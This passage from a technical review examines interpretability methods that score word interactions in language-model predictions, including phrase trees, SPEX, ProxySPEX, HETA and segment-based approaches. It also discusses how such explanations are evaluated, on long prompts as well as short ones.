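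Phrase pairs agreed best with the interactions that people had marked. But when Sun and colleagues removed the top-scored words, phrase pairs did not have the largest effect in any of the 12 combinations of task, model and scoring method. Single words had the largest effect in seven and word pairs in five. They attribute this to the extra words that make a phrase coherent, which often contribute nothing to the prediction. Phrase pairs did better when the test kept only the top-scored words, ranking first in seven of the 12 combinations. A tree of readable phrases has the same drawback, because it includes words like "the" and "of" that help the reader but that the model may not need.

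### What agreement with people can show

A program that looked up the treebank's rating for each phrase would get a perfect correlation in the phrase test without running the model. It would give the same explanation for a good classifier, a bad one and one with random weights. Agreement with human ratings therefore cannot by itself show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

When a classifier is accurate, agreement with human judgement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. A model that judges most reviews correctly probably treats many phrases roughly as people do, so a method that scores "very good" as unfavourable in most reviews is suspect. Agreement is no longer evidence when the model is wrong, which is often when people want an explanation. If a model ignores "not", human raters would mark down a tree that shows this faithfully, although the mistake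 is the model's.

Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM to misread isolated words. Scores computed from each phrase alone reflected these misreadings, and their correlation with human ratings of the phrases fell from 0.559 to 0.09, while the correlations for the sampling methods stayed above 0.55. The ratings alone couldn't show which scores described the model more accurately.

People can also be wrong about which words ought to matter. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied words whose link to sentiment in the data is real but counterintuitive. Without help, participants guessed the direction of the link no better than chance. Most of the study's explanations, which used example texts and patterns, significantly improved their judgements of whether a model should rely on such a word. A tree that scores "problems" as positive may therefore look wrong at first but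 be the most useful explanation in the set.

Feeling that one understands a model is different from being able to predict its decisions. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that no method substantially helped users predict a detector's decisions, though two had small positive effects that weren't significant. The study measured perceived usefulness separately and notes that users may have confused understanding the detector with understanding the task.

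*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) reports a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners about explanations of automatic summaries. The practitioners had no significant preference between scores for whole sentences and a version that split some sentences into scored phrases. They judged explanations based on the similarity of output texts to be more faithful than ones based on the model's own probabilities, a difference that the automated tests did not show. The paper acknowledges that the survey measured perceived fidelity. Sun and colleagues argue that people cannot assess faithfulness at all, because they can't see the model's internal reasoning.

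### The case for readability

A tree explains a prediction only if people can read it. The full list of Möbius coefficients reproduces every output of a model exactly, but for a 20-word sentence it has over a million entries. An explanation has to leave most of them out, and which ones to leave out depends on the reader.

The reply justifies using human judgement to assess the form of an explanation. People can say whether a tree has too many nodes, whether its phrases make sense and whether the display is clear. For example, the three machine-learning experts who helped set the requirements for *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying interactions, wanted to see whether each interaction counted for or against the prediction. That is a reason to display each score's sign, but not to change a score because people expected a different one.

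The most useful test of an explanation is whether it helps readers predict what the model will do with a new input. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test on three question-answering models, using another language model in place of human readers. The reader model was given a passage, a question and one model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Adding the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while adding the most influential word changed it by about one point at most and sometimes lowered it.

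Adding the top words to the top sentence reduced the gain to between 8 and 9 points. Trees may have the same problem because they always include the smaller units, although they also show how those units combine. Rewriting the explanations in more fluent language left a gain of only about 2 points, so explanations that were pleasant to read were not necessarily useful. Sun and colleagues ran a related test with trained models as readers, and phrase pairs helped most in nine of 12 cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats that finding and leaves a study with people to future work.

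Such a study would be simple to run on trees. One group would see the Shapley values for the words in "not very good", another would see the tree that joins "not" to "very good", and both would predict the model's output for "very good". The first group would add 0.08 and 0.23 and expect about 0.3. The second would read the correct answer, 0.9, from the tree. For "not good", the Shapley values would work better because they add up to −0.48, close to the true −0.5, while the tree has no node for that phrase.

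## Long prompts and generated text

A classifier outputs one number per class, so the output to explain is obvious. A generative model gives a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Researchers have to turn that answer into a single number before they can score the words of the prompt.

### Choosing the output to explain

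The usual approach keeps the original answer fixed. A program runs the model on a masked prompt $x_S$ followed by the answer $y_1, \dots, y_K$ that the model gave to the full prompt, and records how probable each answer token is. The number to explain can then be the log-probability of one token, of the whole answer, or an average over its tokens:

$$\log P(y_1 \mid x_S), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y_k \mid x_S, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}), \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y_k \mid x_S, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

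Pramanik and colleagues use the first answer token, and for longer answers they add up the scores from each token. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability of the answer tokens, which is the negative of log-perplexity. Dividing by the number of answer tokens, $K$, shrinks every score for an answer equally, so the sum and the average rank the prompt's words identically, but scores from a single token can rank them very differently. If the answer is "Marie Curie", the prompt matters mainly for "Marie", because "Curie" is almost certain once "Marie" is there. If the answer begins with "The", the first token may depend on hardly anything specific in the prompt.

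Fixing the answer also makes the explanation depend on the answer's exact wording. If masking a word makes the model write "avoid it" instead of "don't go", the probability of the original answer falls even though the meaning has not changed.

The choice between probabilities and their logarithms matters even more for interactions. Suppose each of two sentences doubles the probability of a one-token answer, from 0.1 to 0.2 with either one alone and to 0.4 with both. The second difference is zero for log-probabilities, 0.1 for probabilities and 2.5 for perplexity, which falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5. Papers therefore need to state the scale exactly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the output as perplexity in the main text and log-perplexity in the appendix.

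Some services return only text, without probabilities. For these, *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) requests ten responses to each masked prompt and records the share that pass a test, such as containing the word "no". The standard error is up to 0.16 for a share based on ten responses, and up to 0.32 for a second difference between four such shares. This may be precise enough to score a few long passages, but not to find interactions between words.

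### SPEX

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Measuring the second difference for every pair in the full prompt alone would take 500,501 model runs. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, avoids examining the pairs one by one. It relies on the same sparsity as the Möbius transform, where a few coefficients account for most of the output, but uses the Fourier transform:

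$$F(T) = 2^{-n}\Bigl[\;\sum_{\text{even}} f(S) \;-\; \sum_{\text{odd}} f(S)\Bigr]$$

The first sum covers the masked versions that keep an even number of the words in $T$, and the second covers those that keep an odd number.

The coefficient for a pair of words is a quarter of their second difference, averaged over all contexts with equal weight. In the invented review, the pair "not" and "good" has second differences of −0.9 and −1.1, which average −1.0, so its coefficient is −0.25.

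The Fourier transform is more robust to noise than the Möbius transform. The Möbius coefficient of a group of five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, and their errors accumulate. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, so small errors stay small. Kang and colleagues report that the earlier algorithm from *Learning to Understand*, which searched for Möbius coefficients, fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

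SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

1. Use a random rule to choose 256 masked versions of the prompt, and run the model on each. A small Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, and each sum contains all the coefficients that the rule happens to combine. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of words switched in every version, from present to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its words. Repeating this with different sets gives each coefficient its own pattern of signs.
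3. Work out from the pattern which words the coefficient belongs to. The switched sets come from an error-correcting code, a tool for repairing damaged digital messages, so a few wrong signs do not prevent identification.
4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient on its own, so the program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new.

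The SPEX experiments used three random rules and a code suited to groups of up to about five words. With these settings, SPEX needs 21,504 runs for 20 words and 43,008 for 1,000 words, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Most methods in this report need far fewer than 21,504 runs for a sentence, so SPEX makes sense mainly for long inputs.

The coefficients form a simplified model that predicts the output for any masked prompt. Kang and colleagues tested this model on 10,000 random masked versions of each input and measured its accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real outputs that the predictions explain. They used DistilBERT for film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA.

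| Input | SPEX | LIME | Coefficients SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, but about half of the variation in the long DROP prompts remains unexplained. The result for the longest reviews is less impressive than it looks, because DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens. Unless the researchers worked around this limit, most words in those reviews could not affect the output.

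Fitting all the words and pairs directly is often enough for shorter inputs. On HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, a pairwise fit scored 0.59, slightly better than SPEX at 0.57. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, the pairwise fit scored 0.90 and SPEX scored 0.93.

The test also gives little information about prompts close to the original. A random mask hides each word with probability one half, so nearly all masked versions of a 1,000-word prompt keep between 450 and 550 words. An explanation could predict these outputs well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting two words from the full prompt. A second test started from the full input and removed the words that each method identified as most influential. On long inputs, removing the words identified by SPEX changed the output more than removing those identified by first-order methods.

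In one example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. In 92.1% of cases, the model wrongly rejected the statement that you should not pull the lever. The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most harmful Shapley values. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

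For a Llama model that also usually failed, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in an irrelevant final sentence about not having stretched. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This check is useful because it confirms a prediction based on the explanation with an edit that a person might make to the prompt.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the error-correcting code with machine learning. It runs the language model on randomly masked prompts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees that test which words are present, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They are unrelated to a tree over the text. A decision tree that tests for "not" and then for "good" can represent an interaction between the two words, because it can give "good" a different effect on each branch.

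The program then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trained trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The program can also refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if that improves predictions on data left out of the fit.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on images with captions. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs roughly 15% to 25% more accurately than a linear model with no interactions.

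The tests used budgets of 2 to 8 times $n\log_2 n$ runs, where $n$ is the number of words or other units. For 100 words, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX. For 1,000 words, it is about 20,000 to 80,000, compared with 43,008. The tenfold reduction in runs may therefore not hold for very long prompts, unless a smaller multiple is enough.

### Subsets of large interactions

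ProxySPEX relies on a pattern in the coefficients. If a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets tend to have large ones too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. For each group on the list of the $k$ largest coefficients, they remove one word at a time and check whether the remaining group is also on the list. The rate is the average share of removals that pass this check, with the empty group counted as 100%:

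$$\text{DSR} = \text{average over listed groups of } \frac{\text{removals that leave a listed group}}{\text{words in the group}}$$

The rate was above 80% for every value of $k$ tested, on 20 samples from each of two tasks. One task used a sentiment classifier, the other used the image-caption model CLIP, and neither involved generated text.

The formula makes a high rate fairly easy to get. The only smaller subset of a one-word group is the empty group, whose coefficient is the model's average output. If the empty group is on the list, each one-word group on the list automatically scores 100%. A list with the empty group, 79 one-word groups and 20 pairs would have a rate of 80% even if none of the words in the pairs appeared on it separately. A rate for groups of two or more words would be more informative.

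The success of the boosted trees is better evidence for the pattern, because they easily find an interaction when its smaller parts also have effects. They did poorly on an artificial function of ten five-way interactions without any smaller ones. If a real prompt contains an interaction like that, ProxySPEX will probably miss it.

This pattern should help algorithms that build a tree from the bottom up by looking for strong pairs first. They are less likely to miss an important four-word phrase if some of the pairs inside it are also strong.

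However, one tree may not be able to represent all the important interactions, even when they fit the pattern. Apart from the constant, the five largest coefficients in "not very good" belong to "not", "not" with "good", "good", "very", and "very" with "good". Both pairs fit the pattern because all their single words are on the list, but no single tree can contain both pairs because they overlap. The problem is worse for larger groups. If a group of three words comes with all three of its pairs, a binary tree can show only one of those pairs. The pattern also doesn't require the words in a group to be adjacent.

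The simplified models from SPEX and ProxySPEX could still reduce the computation needed to build trees. The algorithms in earlier sections need outputs for many masked texts, and a simplified model can supply them without running the language model again. Any errors in the simplified model would carry over to the tree, so it would be sensible to check the most important joins on the language model.

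### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) also uses second-order information but returns one score per token. It multiplies a measure of attention by a weighted sum of two measures of influence:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- $M_i$ follows attention through the layers along paths that end at the position of the answer token. It also takes into account the size of the values that attention passes on. The $M_i$ add up to 1.
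- $S_i$ measures curvature, using second derivatives of the answer token's log-probability with respect to the numbers in token $i$'s embedding.
- $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without token $i$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Pramanik and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. All three parts are zero or positive, so the score cannot show whether a token supported or opposed the answer.

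To avoid forming the full Hessian $H$, they estimate the curvature from Hessian products with $m$ random vectors $r_k$ of +1s and −1s:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl\|\Pi_i H(\Pi_i r_k)\bigr\|_1$$

Here $\Pi_i$ keeps the numbers that belong to token $i$ and sets the rest to zero. It appears twice, so the formula measures only how changing token $i$ alters the slope for token $i$ itself. It leaves out the second derivatives between different tokens, which describe interactions. For the polynomial in the first section, $S_i$ would be zero for all three words, even though the second derivative for "not" and "good" is −1.1.

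The appendix instead defines $S_i$ as the sum of the absolute values in all of token $i$'s rows of the Hessian. That version would give 1.3 for "not", 0.3 for "very" and 1.2 for "good". It includes interactions but doesn't show which words interact. Neither version provides the pair scores that a tree-building algorithm needs.

Several approximations reduce the computation needed. The default setting uses a simplified Hessian of rank 64 and divides the prompt into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, the researchers calculated second derivatives only in the last six layers. On 2,048-token inputs, the windows and the simplified Hessian cut the time for 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 580 seconds and lowered AOPC from 0.58 to 0.55. Windows can miss effects that depend on words far apart, a particular risk in long prompts.

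The size of HETA's lead depends heavily on the test. One test hides parts of the input according to their scores and measures how much the model's output changes. On this test, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 and none of the nine other methods scored above 2.05. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA had an AOPC of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT, the next-best method, and 0.52 for integrated gradients. Scores varied by up to 0.04 between runs, so the lead over GiLOT is negligible.

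Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 test prompts by joining an irrelevant story to a passage that contained the answer to a science question. They score each method by subtracting its attribution on the story from its attribution on the relevant words. If the attributions add up to 1, as they say, the score cannot exceed 1, but they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. The calculation must differ from the description, which makes these scores hard to interpret.

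Removing any one of the method's three parts lowered its score in a deletion test that replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a plausible alternative. The full method scored 0.63, compared with 0.53 without the Hessian, 0.49 without the divergence and 0.45 without the attention measure. The Hessian, which is the second-order part, helps in this test but contributes the least of the three.

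### Segments chosen without measuring interactions

Another way to handle a long prompt is to use larger units. A prompt of 1,000 tokens might contain 50 sentences, which have only 1,225 pairs. PartitionSHAP, MExGen and CafGa use larger units, but none chooses the units by measuring interactions.

PartitionSHAP is part of SHAP, a software library for explanations based on Shapley values. It takes a hierarchy of the input and calculates Owen values, a version of Shapley values that considers only the orders that keep the members of each group together. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of model runs needed for an exact calculation grows with the square of the number of words instead of doubling with each added word.

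If the hierarchy for the invented review groups "very" with "good", there are four such orders. The scores are −0.75 for "not", 0.10 for "very" and 0.25 for "good", and "very good" scores 0.35, the sum of the scores for "very" and "good". If the hierarchy groups "not" with "very" instead, "good" scores 0.20. The grouping therefore affects the word scores, but the phrase's score includes no separate interaction term. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a guide to the method, notes that the method often credits a group without dividing the credit among its members. This suits text, where it can make sense to credit a whole passage.

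According to Boyle and colleagues, MExGen, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, first scores the largest units, such as paragraphs, and then divides only the highest-scoring one into smaller units. This saves many runs but can miss important details elsewhere. For example, if two paragraphs state the same fact, masking either one may barely change the answer. A method that masks one paragraph at a time would then give both a low score and never divide them.

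CafGa lets people choose the segments. In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly declined to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who disliked raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the explanation's score on a deletion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The new scores showed that the model had used the specific facts it needed. CafGa still gives each segment only a first-order score, so the user has to infer that the facts worked together.

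In the user study, ten people made explanations with CafGa for five kinds of task, including sentiment analysis and questions about long articles. Four other people who work with AI then compared these explanations with automatic ones and chose the most helpful in each set. They chose CafGa's 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Of the ten people who made explanations, the six with machine-learning experience rated the tool 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while the four novices rated it 3.0.

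The study is small, and the judges rated helpfulness instead of predicting what the model would do. People also tend to choose segments that make sense to other people, which gives CafGa an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. The result is a good reason to let readers adjust how finely an explanation divides the text, but it doesn't show that the segments people choose match the units the model uses.

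### Irrelevant text in long prompts

Many second-order methods start from first-order scores, which can be badly wrong in long prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence containing a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the answer was correct, they measured how much of the total score went to the instructions, the password sentence and the question, which were the only parts that should have mattered.

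In tests of seven first-order methods, including gradient times input and sampled Shapley values, more than half of the total score went to irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts. The tests mainly used LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same score, and at 10,000 tokens the share going to irrelevant text exceeded 90%. Much of that share went to punctuation marks and common words such as "the".

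These totals exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants to find the most important words. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 1 each and 9,900 irrelevant ones score 0.05 each. The irrelevant tokens account for 83% of the total, but every relevant token still ranks above all of them. The totals matter more when a method scores a phrase or paragraph by adding up its word scores, because a long irrelevant paragraph can then outrank a short relevant sentence.

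Second-order scores can inherit the fault, depending on how they use the first-order ones. The metagame and the measure of Ju and colleagues are both based on how much one word's score changes when another word is missing. If a comma wrongly scores 0.2 in every version of the prompt, the change is zero and the error disappears from the interactions.

The error does not cancel if the first-order scores are shares of a fixed total, as attention weights are. Suppose ten irrelevant tokens each receive a tenth of the total. Removing one raises each of the others to a ninth, so every pair appears to interact even though the model's answer has not changed. Tokens that wrongly receive large shares would produce the largest false interactions.

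Hierarchical efficiency cannot correct such errors either. If the comma's first-order score is wrong, at least one of the parts that add up to it must be wrong too.

SPEX and methods based on second differences avoid this problem because they work directly from the model's outputs. Their weakness in long prompts is the large number of pairs. If all 499,500 scores were normally distributed noise, about 32 would still be more than four standard deviations from zero. An algorithm that always joins the highest-scoring pair would build its first groups from this noise.

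The password test would be easy to adapt for interactions. One sentence could say that the password is the name of the guard's dog, and a distant sentence could give the dog's name. The model needs both sentences to answer, so a good method should assign that pair a strong interaction and pairs of irrelevant sentences scores near zero. A tree restricted to unbroken spans would fail this test even with perfect scores, because it couldn't group the two sentences without including the text between them.
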